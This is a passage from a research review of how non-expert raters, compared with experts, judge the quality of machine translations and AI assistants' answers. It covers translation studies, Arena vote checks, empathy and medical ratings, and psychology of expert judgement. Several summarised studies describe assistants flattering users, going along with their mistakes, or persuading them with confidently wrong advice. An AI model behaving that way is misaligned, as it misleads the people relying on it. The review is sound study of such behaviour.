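| English to German, human (3) | 5.18 | 4.79 |
| English to German, machine (7) | 5.00 | 3.68 |
| Chinese to English, human (2) | 5.06 | 4.32 |
| Chinese to English, machine (8) | 5.01 | 3.98 |

The professionals scored human translations 1.11 points above machine translations in German and 0.34 points above in English. The crowd workers' gaps were 0.18 and 0.05, about a sixth as large in both cases. This compression is much stronger than in the 2018 study, and ordinary noise cannot produce it.

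The crowd workers were also more lenient, especially toward the weaker translations. They gave the best German translation 0.15 points more than the professionals did, and the worst 1.53 points more. In a straight-line fit across all ten German versions, the crowd's score rose by about 0.2 points for each one-point rise in the professionals' score. The crowd's averages were close to 5, so the upper limit of the scale may explain part of this narrowing, but probably not all of it. The professionals also scored two of the human translations near 5, at 5.16 and 4.90, a difference of 0.26 points, while the crowd workers' scores for the same two differed by 0.11.

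Workers who click without reading have zero sensitivity to quality, so a careless minority could narrow the differences between average ratings as much as a whole crowd of attentive people who know little about translation. The study collected one rating per passage from 346 crowd workers and three per passage from teams of six professionals. It did not measure how much effort each group made.

The crowd also reversed some of the professionals' preferences. For one of the German versions, linguists had paraphrased an existing human translation as much as they could. The professionals rated it 4.32, above every machine, while the crowd workers rated it 5.04, slightly below two of the machines. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check against the original. In Chinese to English, the crowd ranked a machine translation first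 and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten.

These results are harder to explain by uniform scaling, in which every gap shrinks by the same factor, than the 2018 ones. In Chinese to English, the crowd workers' scores for the eight machines ranged over 0.28 points and the professionals' over only 0.14, yet the crowd workers scored machines and human translators almost the same. Uniform scaling could not produce this pattern, although part of the crowd's wider spread may come from which workers happened to rate which system.

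A separate team of professionals marked individual errors in the same translations, counting 5 points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. The best German human translation averaged 0.75 error points per passage, and the best German machine translation averaged 2.02. In both languages, every human translation had a lower error score than every machine translation. This supports the professionals' ratings, although translators produced both the ratings and the error scores.

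### Language pairs without compression

*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) again compared translators with non-translators as judges, on three language pairs from a 2019 competition. The non-translators were native speakers of the target language with an advanced command of the source language, which removes one weakness of the 2018 study. Each judge compared human translations with the best machine's output on about 300 sentences.

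Translators and non-translators judged English-to-Russian translations almost identically. Excluding ties, the four translators preferred the human version in 55% of their votes and the two non-translators in 56%. Agreement within each group was also nearly the same, with kappas of 0.239 and 0.238. Both groups significantly preferred the human translation, so non-translators were enough to refute the claim of parity that came out of the competition.

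This is weaker evidence against compression than it looks. If every vote is independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from a preference about 6 percentage points stronger among non-translators to one about 5 points stronger among translators. The translators' preference was only 5 points above an even split, so a large reduction in the non-translators' true preference could have gone unnoticed.

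From English to German, neither group had a clear preference. Two translators chose the human version in 51% of decided votes and three non-translators in 46%, and the difference between the groups isn't significant either. Because the translators saw almost no gap, this comparison can't show whether non-translators see a smaller one.

In German-to-English translation, two translators preferred one human translation to the machine's in 60% of decided votes, while the only non-translator preferred it in 22%. On the log-odds scale of Bradley-Terry scores, these preferences are 0.39 and −1.26, so the non-translator's was about three times as strong, in the opposite direction. Noise or insensitivity to quality would have produced a roughly even split, so the non-translator was judging quite consistently by a different standard.

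The competition had a second human translation of the same German texts, and the non-translator preferred it to the one the translators favoured. This second translation was closer to the machine's wording, as measured by overlapping phrases. The non-translator may have liked literal translations, as the crowd workers in the previous study seemed to, but Toral did not test that explanation. The reversal could also reflect one person's taste, since there was only one non-translator.

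### Arena's votes and its experts

The best-known comparison for chat assistants is the vote-quality check that Chiang and colleagues published in 2024. They took 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b and 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and had two experts judge each battle again without knowing which model was which. All three models are now outdated, but they differed enough in quality to make the comparison useful. The table gives GPT-4-Turbo's win rate and the equivalent Elo lead.

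| Opponent | Arena users | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 81.2% (254) | 89.4% (370) | 86.9% (329) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% (203) | 82.5% (269) | 89.4% (370) |

In score terms, users kept about 73% of the experts' average lead over Llama and 63% of their average lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo.

All four comparisons between users and an expert suggest that users narrow the gap between models, but some are stronger evidence than others. If every vote named a winner, the win rates and agreement figures can be used to work out how often two judges disagreed in each direction. In battles between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the second expert chose GPT-4-Turbo 24 times when the user had chosen GPT-3.5-Turbo, and did the opposite only 3 times, which is very unlikely to be chance. For the first expert the numbers were 26 and 16, which could easily be chance. The leads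 that the two experts gave the stronger model also differ by 101 points, more than the 66 points between the first expert's lead and the users'.

Chiang and colleagues emphasise how often users and experts agreed, which was between 73% and 83% of the time, and conclude that the votes are of decent quality. Those percentages are less impressive when one model wins most of the battles. Suppose that a user and the first expert voted independently in the Llama battles, each with the win rates in the table. They would still agree on

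0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 74.6%

of battles. The actual figure was 72.8%. Users and this expert agreed about which model was better overall, but hardly at all about which battles were the exceptions. The second expert did somewhat better, with 77.8% agreement against 73.0% expected by chance. The experts agreed with each other on 89.8% of the Llama battles, well above chance, but on only 79.4% of the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles, where chance alone would give 75.6%.

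The check does not isolate expertise, because the graduate students who served as experts were also told to look up facts. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the users' extra disagreement to mistakes and overlooked factual errors, which an ordinary user with the same instructions might also have caught. The users also had an advantage over the experts, who had to guess what the users wanted from the questions they had written.

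Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check in *VisionArena* on Arena's section for questions about images. Four PhD students labelled 516 battles, and Bradley-Terry scores fitted to their combined labels had a correlation of 0.88 with the scores from users' votes. On 100 battles that three experts labelled, users and experts agreed 72% of the time and experts agreed with each other 77%, leaving out ties. Counting ties, the figures were 56% and 59%.

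The correlation suggests that users and experts would rank the models in nearly the same order. It doesn't measure compression, because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. If every gap between models were exactly twice as large in the experts' scores as in the users', the correlation would still be 1. To look for compression, the researchers would have had to compare the spread of the two sets of scores.

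### Code that people can run

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a version of Arena for programming in which visitors can run both models' code before they vote, for example by playing the game or clicking through the website that each model wrote. To check the votes, two programmers with more than five years' experience judged 470 of the sessions again. They ran all the code and tried out the results, with up to ten minutes for each comparison.

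One programmer agreed with the original voters in 80.4% of sessions and the other in 86.0%. The two programmers agreed with each other in 83.2%, so on average they were as likely to agree with a voter as with each other. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.61 and 0.72 with the voters and 0.67 between the programmers. This is the closest match between users and experts in any of the studies of chat assistants.

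However, many of the voters may have been experts. The researchers had recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience, nearly half of them with a PhD, to add votes to those from the public, and they kept only sessions with at least two rounds of conversation in which the code had run. Visitors with no programming knowledge may well have been rare in such a sample. The study also doesn't report separate win rates for the two programmers, so the gap between strong and weak assistants can't be compared across experts and non-experts. The study suggests that people who can run the code judge it much as experienced programmers do, but it doesn't establish this for beginners.

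### Emotional support

Experts and lay people also disagree when they judge attempts to comfort someone, although comforting seems to require less specialist knowledge than translation or programming. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Three experts and a larger group of crowd workers scored the replies on 21 questions from four questionnaires, three existing and one new. One question asked how far the supporter had validated the other person's emotions. People wrote the replies, so the study concerns the judges rather than any particular assistant.

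Median agreement was 0.58 between two experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The crowd workers were more lenient, giving higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

Other results suggest that the crowd workers also saw less difference between good replies and bad ones. In one conversation, the supporter replied that "we all wish things were different". Experts called this dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but a second thought the reply validated the person's emotions, a third thought it encouraged them to say more, and a fourth thought it showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way.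 If crowd workers see the strengths of good replies in bad ones, their scores for the two will be closer together, although Kumar and colleagues did not measure that gap directly.

The experts may also have worked harder than the crowd. Crowd workers who received an hour of training still scored differently from the experts, and averaging several people's scores did not remove the difference either. But one of the datasets included ratings from the people who had asked for support, and on six of nine questions the crowd's scores were closer to theirs than the experts' were. The researchers caution that this may only be because the crowd and the support-seekers both tended to give high scores.

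*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in GPT-5.6's replies to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. The model answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The "friend" more often endorsed the writer's version of events, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame. The "therapist" endorsed it less often and offered other interpretations more strongly. Lay raters nevertheless found the personas similarly helpful.

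The same study tested whether lay people could spot the endorsement. A majority vote of lay raters caught 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified, and correctly cleared 86% of the replies without endorsement. These two error rates determine how far a difference between assistants would shrink in lay people's labels:

observed difference = (0.60 + 0.86 − 1) × true difference = 0.46 × true difference

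Suppose one assistant endorses the user's story in 40% of replies and another in 20%. If lay raters make errors at the same rate for both assistants, they would report endorsement in about 32% and 23%, so the 20-point difference would look like 9 points.

That calculation is about whether raters detected one behaviour, not how helpful they found the replies. Lay raters who noticed the endorsement may not have minded it, or may have liked it. Chi and colleagues also argue only that endorsement could plausibly make a conflict worse, and they did not follow the writers to see whether it did. Their lay ratings are consistent with compression, but to measure it, clinicians would have to rate the same replies for helpfulness on the same scale.

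### Medical and safety advice

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five doctors and ten lay people judged the same 90 answers that ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to medical questions. Everyone judged every answer without knowing which model had written it, which is a good design. But the doctors rated qualities such as medical accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated how easy each answer was to understand and act on, and how much they trusted it. Because the two groups rated different qualities, comparing their ratings would not show whether lay people see a smaller gap between models than doctors do. Asking both groups one common question, such as how helpful each answer was overall, would have made that comparison possible.

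*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) tested four chatbots' advice for people being harassed or controlled through phones, accounts or tracking devices. Experts judged some answers perfect and others imperfect. Participants then rated how confident they were that they could follow the advice and how difficult it would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between perfect and imperfect answers.

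Participants favoured a chatbot called Aimee, giving it the highest average confidence rating and the lowest difficulty rating. Yet it supplied only 2 of the 22 perfect answers, while GPT supplied 10. This hints that participants rated a weaker chatbot more highly, perhaps because they judged quality poorly. But they may have accurately judged something else, since bad advice can be easy to follow. The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence because there were so few perfect answers.

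### Compression, reversal and no difference

Only the translation studies and Arena's vote check provide a gap for each group. The next table sorts their results. A negative number means that non-experts preferred the other side. TrueSkill points, rating points and log-odds are different units, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. For Arena, the expert figure is the average for the two experts.

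| Comparison | Unit | Expert gap | Non-expert gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toral and colleagues, human over Google | TrueSkill | 5.71 | 3.59 | Compression |
| Toral and colleagues, human over Microsoft | TrueSkill | 1.05 | 0.38 | Compression, uncertain |
| Freitag and colleagues, human over machine, to German | 0–6 rating | 1.11 | 0.18 | Compression |
| Freitag and colleagues, human over machine, to English | 0–6 rating | 0.34 | 0.05 | Compression |
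| Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13b | Log-odds | 2.01 | 1.46 | Compression, uncertain |
| Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo over GPT-3.5-Turbo | Log-odds | 1.84 | 1.17 | Compression |
| Freitag and colleagues, paraphrase over best machine, to German | 0–6 rating | 0.37 | −0.07 | Reversal, slight |
| Toral, human over machine, German to English | Log-odds | 0.39 | −1.26 | Reversal, one non-expert |
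| Toral, human over machine, English to Russian | Log-odds | 0.21 | 0.24 | No difference |
| Toral, human over machine, English to German | Log-odds | 0.06 | −0.14 | No clear difference |

The most common result, in both translation and chat, is that non-experts rate strong and weak systems closer together than experts do. The non-experts' gap was about a sixth the size of the experts' in one study and almost three quarters in another. The first study used anonymous crowd workers, who may have been careless, while the second used Arena users, who had chosen to take part and were asking their own questions. These differences could affect the size of the gap as much as knowledge of the subject does.

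The two studies by Toral came closest to giving experts and non-experts the same task under the same conditions. They are also the smallest, with 19 judges in total, and their results conflict. One found compression, while the other found one null result, one reversal and one case with no clear gap to compress. For chat assistants, a much larger comparison is possible with a dataset such as MultiPref, in which experts and crowdworkers judged the same pairs of answers.

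## Why non-experts miss differences in quality

Non-experts often see a smaller gap between strong and weak work than experts do, but the experiments described so far don't show why. Perhaps they judge an answer by its style because they can't judge its content. They may have no way to check the answer, or they may never find out which of their past judgements were wrong. Some may see the difference and not care about it. Psychologists and economists studied all these possibilities long before AI assistants existed, and a few recent experiments are directly relevant to them.

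### Measuring expertise without an answer key

Researchers who study expert judgement must first decide who the experts are. Qualifications are only a rough guide, and in fields such as livestock judging or auditing there is often no answer key to test people against. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index doesn't need one. It measures whether people give different scores to different items and the same score to the same item on different occasions, since any good judge must do both.

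index = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is usually the variance of a judge's average scores for different items. Inconsistency is the variance of the judge's repeated scores for the same item, averaged across items. For example, a pharmacist and a lay person might each score three answers on a seven-point scale, then score them again a month later.

| Answer | Pharmacist's scores | Lay person's scores |
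|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | 4, 5 |
| Second | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Third | 7, 6 | 6, 5 |

The pharmacist's averages are 1.5, 4 and 6.5, with a variance of 6.25. The variance within each pair of scores averages 0.33. Dividing the first variance by the second gives an index of about 19. The lay person is exactly as consistent, but their averages run only from 4.5 to 5.5, with a variance of 0.25, so their index is 0.75. Because variance is based on squared differences, a fivefold drop in sensitivity cuts the index by a factor of 25. Someone who chose scores at random would typically get about 0.5, so an index of 0.75 is little evidence that this lay person can tell the answers apart.

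The index is closely related to the ratio of sensitivity to noise, which determines how people vote, but the repeated scores also show sensitivity and noise separately.

The index does not measure whether a rater is right. A rater who swapped the pharmacist's scores for the first and third answers would also get 19. A rater who always gave long answers a 7 and short ones a 1 would have zero inconsistency, and therefore an infinite index.

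This problem may occur in practice. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The three groups did not differ significantly on the index, and flight experience made no difference to their scores. The geography students may have known a lot about weather, or they may have responded very consistently to things that matter little to a pilot. A researcher would need an outside measure of the real risk to tell which.

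### Judging by appearance

People can be good at telling things apart but do it by the wrong features. In a well-known study published in 1981, the psychologists Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked physics PhD students, and undergraduates who had taken a mechanics course, to sort textbook problems into groups. Both sets of students made about the same number of groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs or sloping planes. The PhD students grouped them by the physical law needed for the solution, so a problem about a spring might go with one about a slope because both depended on the conservation of energy. Psychologists call the objects surface features and the laws deep features.

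The surface features of an assistant's answer include its length, tone and layout, which anyone can see. Whether the answer is true is a deep feature. Suppose experts give substance a weight of 0.8 and style a weight of 0.2, while non-experts do the opposite. The gap that either group sees between two assistants is then

gap = (weight on substance × lead in substance) + (weight on style × lead in style)

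If the strong assistant leads by one unit in both, experts and non-experts see the same gap of 1.0. If the two assistants write equally well, the experts' gap is 0.8 and the non-experts' is 0.2. If the strong assistant is half a unit worse in style, as with the terse warning about ibuprofen, the experts' gap is 0.7 and the non-experts' is −0.2, meaning the non-experts prefer the weaker assistant. The same people's ratings can therefore show no compression, strong compression or reversal, depending on which assistants they compare. Compression should get worse as weak assistants learn to write as well as strong ones.

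Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. They had several language models, all now obsolete, summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the models to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

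| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in about twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones, but the crowd workers found errors in less than a third as many assertive answers as cautious ones. If every answer the crowd workers flagged did contain an error, they caught more than half of the faulty cautious answers but only about a tenth of the faulty assertive ones. The earlier calculation for emotional support assumed that raters miss the same share of cases for both assistants. If they miss a larger share in confident prose, the less accurate assistant can be rated higher.

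Judging from their percentages, the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each style, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The crowd's shortfall on assertive answers is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show the effect of expertise alone, because the researchers were not specialists in the topics and may simply have looked harder. The crowd workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers. At the study's median pay of just over £13 an hour, that suggests they spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

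The crowd workers were at least paying attention. In a related test, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced one of the two answers with an answer to a different request, and the workers scored the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time. They also marked these answers as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. They seem to have decided the answer was bad overall and then found errors to match.

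When a separate group of crowd workers gave overall scores from 1 to 5, refusals lowered the score most and factual errors lowered it much less. This may understate how much people care about facts, since the crowd workers who listed the errors had missed most of them. Overall scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. They also correlated strongly with how assertive the answers seemed (0.68), but Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness made answers seem better or the other way round.

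In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much the assistant's arguments matter. They asked psychology students 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then gave them advice on five. In one experiment with 420 students, some discussed each question with GPT-4.5, while others saw only one line stating which answer was supposedly correct. The last question was one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the advice was always wrong. Of the students who had a conversation, 42% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the one line.

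But the conversations also contained useful information. In the first four rounds, when GPT-4.5 disagreed with students who never learned which answers were right, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. The bare line did slightly worse when it was right (25%) than when it was wrong (32%). So the students could partly tell good arguments from bad ones, at least on questions where they already had firm opinions. However, each student's assistant was either always right or always wrong in these rounds, so impressions from one conversation may have carried over to the next.

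In another experiment, Jones and colleagues used either GPT-5 or another person as the adviser. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. On the last question, people accepted the human adviser's answer 65% of the time when it was true and 33% when it was false, a gap of 32 points. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%, a gap of 15 points. This is consistent with fluent argument making true and false claims harder to tell apart, but the difference between the two gaps could be chance.

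### Answers that are hard to check

Economists have a separate explanation for why customers pay for poor service. A shopper can see a shirt's colour before buying it and learn how tinned fish tastes by eating it, but Michael Darby and Edi Karni pointed out in 1973 that some qualities stay hidden even after the purchase. Their example was the removal of an appendix. Patients feel the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so they have to take the surgeon's word that the operation was necessary. Economists now call such products credence goods.

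People cannot judge much of the advice they get from AI assistants by whether it seems to work. A man who takes ibuprofen for his back will probably feel better and could honestly report that the advice worked, even if the drug is damaging his kidneys, because kidney damage often causes no symptoms at first. By contrast, he could judge a joke immediately and a recipe once he had eaten the dish. The narrowing of ratings should therefore be mild where people can test an answer by using it. This may be why BigCodeArena's voters, who could run the code, agreed with experienced programmers as often as the programmers agreed with each other.

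In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. The researchers then picked 30 accurate GPT-3 answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 answers written by doctors, and showed each of 96 lay people ten of these answers without saying who or what had written them.

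On five-point scales, the lay people gave the accurate AI answers an average of 4.26 for trustworthiness and 4.03 for completeness. The inaccurate AI answers averaged 4.06 and 3.77, and the doctors' answers averaged the lowest, at 3.85 and 3.55. The lay people called 95% of the accurate AI answers and 87% of the inaccurate ones valid. Shekar and colleagues report statistically significant differences between the accurate AI answers and the doctors' answers, but not between the two kinds of AI answer.

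Lay people rated the accurate answers slightly higher than the inaccurate ones for trust and completeness, by about 0.2 standard deviations each. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a lay person who saw one accurate and one inaccurate answer would trust the accurate one more about 56% of the time. The raters also had little to help them tell the two kinds of AI answer apart, since they were similar in length (44 and 40 words on average) and did not differ significantly in reading ease. People said they understood both very well (4.58 and 4.48 out of 5), but a person can understand a sentence about drug interactions without knowing whether it is true.

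The study cannot show how much smaller the gap was for lay participants than for physicians, because lay participants rated trust and physicians rated accuracy. Even on a common scale, the comparison would be biased, because the researchers sorted the answers by the same physicians' verdicts. Any answer that these four happened to judge harshly went into the inaccurate group, so a new panel of physicians would probably see a smaller difference. "Inaccurate" was also a fairly loose label, since it included answers that received three verdicts of "maybe" and one "yes". Shekar and colleagues expect the same problem with newer models, but they tested only GPT-3.

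Buyers of credence goods often rely on the seller's credentials. In a further experiment, the same researchers told some people that a doctor had written all the answers. This increased their trust in the accurate AI answers, compared with people who believed an AI had written them. The label had no clear effect on trust in the inaccurate answers, which suggests that the lay people still had some sense of which answers were better.

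Experts can compare an answer with what they already know. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, watched 13 users of a business software platform take a timed exam about it with an AI assistant's help. The experts mostly used the assistant to confirm what they already thought, while the others used it to learn the answer. The researchers noticed that experts were more likely to recognise and ignore the assistant's false statements, which non-experts often accepted. They do not report how often this happened, and the study had only four experts and five novices, so this is only an observation. The novices also tended to repeat the exam's wording in their questions, sometimes word for word, although they had been told not to. People who cannot rephrase a question will probably struggle to check the answer.

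Outside an experiment, novices and experts may not get the same reply. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 people with little experience of chatbots to rank the most useful items in survival scenarios and then discuss their rankings with GPT-4o. People who began with worse rankings received worse advice, partly because the model repeated their mistakes. The study did not collect helpfulness ratings, but a novice may rate a strong assistant lower than an expert does because it actually helped the novice less.

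### Learning without feedback

Even someone who cannot check a single answer might learn over time which assistant to trust. In a joint 2009 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The situation must be regular enough that the available clues predict the outcome, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those clues. Experienced firefighters and nurses can meet both conditions. Stock pickers generally can't, however long they have been doing it, because the clues they use don't predict much.

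Most users of AI assistants get plenty of practice but little feedback. Jones and colleagues tested the effect of feedback in their 420-student experiment. The assistant was either right in all of the first four rounds or wrong in all of them, and only half of the students learned the correct answer after each round. In the fifth round, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

Among the students who had conversations and received feedback, 67% accepted the false advice if the assistant had been right until then, and 21% if it had been wrong. These students learned from the feedback whether their assistant had been reliable, which made those with a reliable one easier to mislead when it gave bad advice. Without feedback, 38% accepted the false advice if the assistant had been right and 48% if it had been wrong. That difference could easily be chance, so four wrong answers in a row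 had no measurable effect on the assistant's influence.

Two smaller experiments by the same team are more relevant to helpfulness ratings. At the end of each, students rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in real life and how often it had been wrong. The first experiment, with 123 students, gave feedback and the second, with 128, did not. In both, "always right" and "always wrong" refer to the first four rounds.

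| Rating | Always right | Always wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would follow its advice, with feedback | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Would follow its advice, no feedback | 4.5 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| How often it was wrong, with feedback | 3.0 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| How often it was wrong, no feedback | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

On both questions, the ratings gap between the assistants was a little under 40% as large without feedback as with it. The students in the two experiments came from the same pool and knew equally little physics, so the gap narrowed without any difference in expertise. The two experiments ran at different times, so other explanations are possible. But the larger experiment, which assigned feedback at random, gave similar results. Students rated the accurate assistant as significantly more reliable only when they received feedback.

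The table also suggests why people without feedback seem so generous. Trust started high and fell only when students learned that the assistant had been wrong, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and grow as an assistant proved reliable. People who never find out about the mistakes therefore keep giving both assistants good ratings.

An assistant that is always wrong is an extreme case, and the differences between real assistants are much harder to learn from experience. Suppose one is right 90% of the time and another 80%, and a user asks each five questions and later learns which answers were right. The weaker assistant will make no more mistakes than the stronger one about half the time. Averaging over many users would solve this, but only if each of them can recognise a mistake.

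Feedback also has to show what caused the result. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025), 24 undergraduates who were new to machine learning tried to repair two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but one was instructed to go along with the student's mistaken ideas. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the ordinary chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. Yet they gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness and reliability, with no significant difference. Half of the students noticed no difference between the chatbots, and another five noticed only unrelated differences, such as tone or formatting.

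These students could get feedback at any time by running the program and seeing how well it performed. After working with the better chatbot, they agreed more strongly that the program had improved. But some attributed the difference to their own questions. One student blamed a poor result with the agreeable chatbot on having asked it uninformed questions. Another rated the better chatbot as unreliable because it kept pointing out a fault that the student wrongly believed did not exist.

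The study shows non-experts overlooking a large difference in how much they were helped, but it had no expert raters, so it can't show whether experts would have done better. It was also small. The researchers chose the number of students to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a smaller difference in the helpfulness ratings.

### Seeing a difference without valuing it

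So far, low sensitivity has meant failing to notice something. But a person's score also depends on how much they care about what they notice:

sensitivity = share of the difference noticed × points given for it

A rater can have a sensitivity of 0.5 either by noticing half of the difference in quality and giving it full weight, or by noticing all of it and giving it half weight. The ratings look the same in both cases, but only the first rater would benefit from training in how to spot errors.

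Lay readers can notice differences between replies and still rate them as about equally helpful. Chi and colleagues showed each of 94 lay readers one post from a person in distress, along with GPT-5.6's default, friend and therapist replies. The readers did not know which was which, but they identified the role correctly 48% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Their average helpfulness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, were 2.73 for the default reply, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist.

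Chi and colleagues decided in advance to treat the friend and the therapist as equally helpful if their ratings differed by less than half a point. The estimated difference was 0.10 points in the friend's favour, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.27. Because the whole interval is within the half-point margin, this is stronger evidence of a small gap than a non-significant difference alone would be.

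The readers mainly recognised the therapist's manner, which made no difference to their ratings. They could recognise it without noticing the feature that worried the researchers, that the friend more often takes the writer's side, and many of them probably missed it. When individual lay raters looked specifically for such endorsement, they hardly agreed with each other (a coefficient of 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement). The two clinically trained raters, using a slightly different measure, reached only 0.40.

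Researchers could test this by pointing out the endorsement and asking people to rate the replies again. If the gap widened, people had missed something they cared about; otherwise, they had already noticed it or did not mind it. Hosking and colleagues ran a similar test in which some people checked answers for a list of factual and other errors before giving overall scores. Their scores tracked those errors more closely than the scores of people who had not seen the list, which suggests that people care about errors once they look for them. However, the first group marked the errors themselves, so a general dislike of an answer could have affected both their error marks and their overall scores.

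### Judging one's own judgement

Non-experts might do less harm to a comparison if they knew when to abstain, but a 1999 paper by Justin Kruger and David Dunning argues that they don't. Students who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic were on average at the 12th percentile, but they put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to recognise a good answer as to produce one, so those who lack the skills cannot recognise their own mistakes. In one experiment, students also marked other people's grammar tests, and those with the lowest scores marked less accurately than those with the highest.

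Critics reply that much of the Dunning-Kruger pattern is a statistical artefact. Suppose everyone guesses that they are at the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is about 12.5, then overestimate themselves by about 47.5 points on average, and the top quarter, whose true average is about 87.5, underestimate themselves by about 27.5. This happens even though nobody in the example has more insight into their own ability than anyone else. A less extreme version of the pattern appears whenever people's estimates are only loosely related to their scores, and low scorers overestimate themselves more if most people also think they are better than average.

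In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test results, using methods designed to avoid the artefact. They found little sign that low scorers judged themselves less accurately than others. A year later, Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths repeated the grammar and logic tests with thousands of people, and concluded that low scorers were somewhat worse at telling which of their answers were correct. Unskilled people are therefore probably worse at judging their own performance in some tasks, but by much less than the original graphs suggest.

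The criticism concerns how people rate themselves, so it does not weaken the direct evidence that non-experts judge other people's translations, or an assistant's answers, less accurately than experts do. The criticism matters more for anyone hoping to improve ratings by asking raters how sure they are. In Shekar and colleagues' first experiment, lay people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each medical answer and rated their confidence. They were right about half the time, no better than chance. For the doctors' answers, their confidence averaged 3.94 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so keeping only the confident guesses would hardly have improved the results.

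## Whether the expert's larger gap is the right one

Compression is measured against experts' ratings, so calling it a mistake assumes that the experts' gap is the true one. That assumption is fair when raters judge which translation has fewer errors, but it is less safe when they judge helpfulness, because a better answer doesn't always help a particular person more.

### Quality and benefit

Suppose a volunteer who has just taken over a choir's accounts asks two assistants how to total the members' payments by month. The strong assistant explains how to build a summary table that updates itself, catches duplicate payments and flags any date typed in the wrong format. The weak one gives a formula to copy into twelve cells, which works if every date is in the right format, as they all are this year. The volunteer would skip the harder parts of the strong assistant's answer and would get the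 correct totals in about twenty minutes with either answer. An accountant scores the strong answer 5 and the weak one 3, while the volunteer gives both a 4.

The accountant is right about the quality of the answers. The volunteer is right about their benefit, meaning how much better off each answer leaves a beginner than no answer at all. A crude formula shows how the two can differ:

benefit = quality of the answer × share of it that the user can use

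If the answers are worth 8 and 5 units to someone who can use all of them, an accountant gains 3 more units from the strong assistant. A beginner who can use half of the first answer and 80% of the second gains 4 units from each. (The formula ignores any harm that a half-understood answer might do.)

This beginner's ratings would show no gap, even though the beginner hasn't failed to notice or to care. But a beginner who couldn't tell the answers apart would also give both a 4, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the judgement was sound or lucky. Whether the answers are equally useful also depends on when they are judged. If someone mistypes a payment date next spring, the weak assistant's formula will leave that payment out of the total, and the strong assistant's answer will turn out to have been more useful.

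### How a small gap can be accurate

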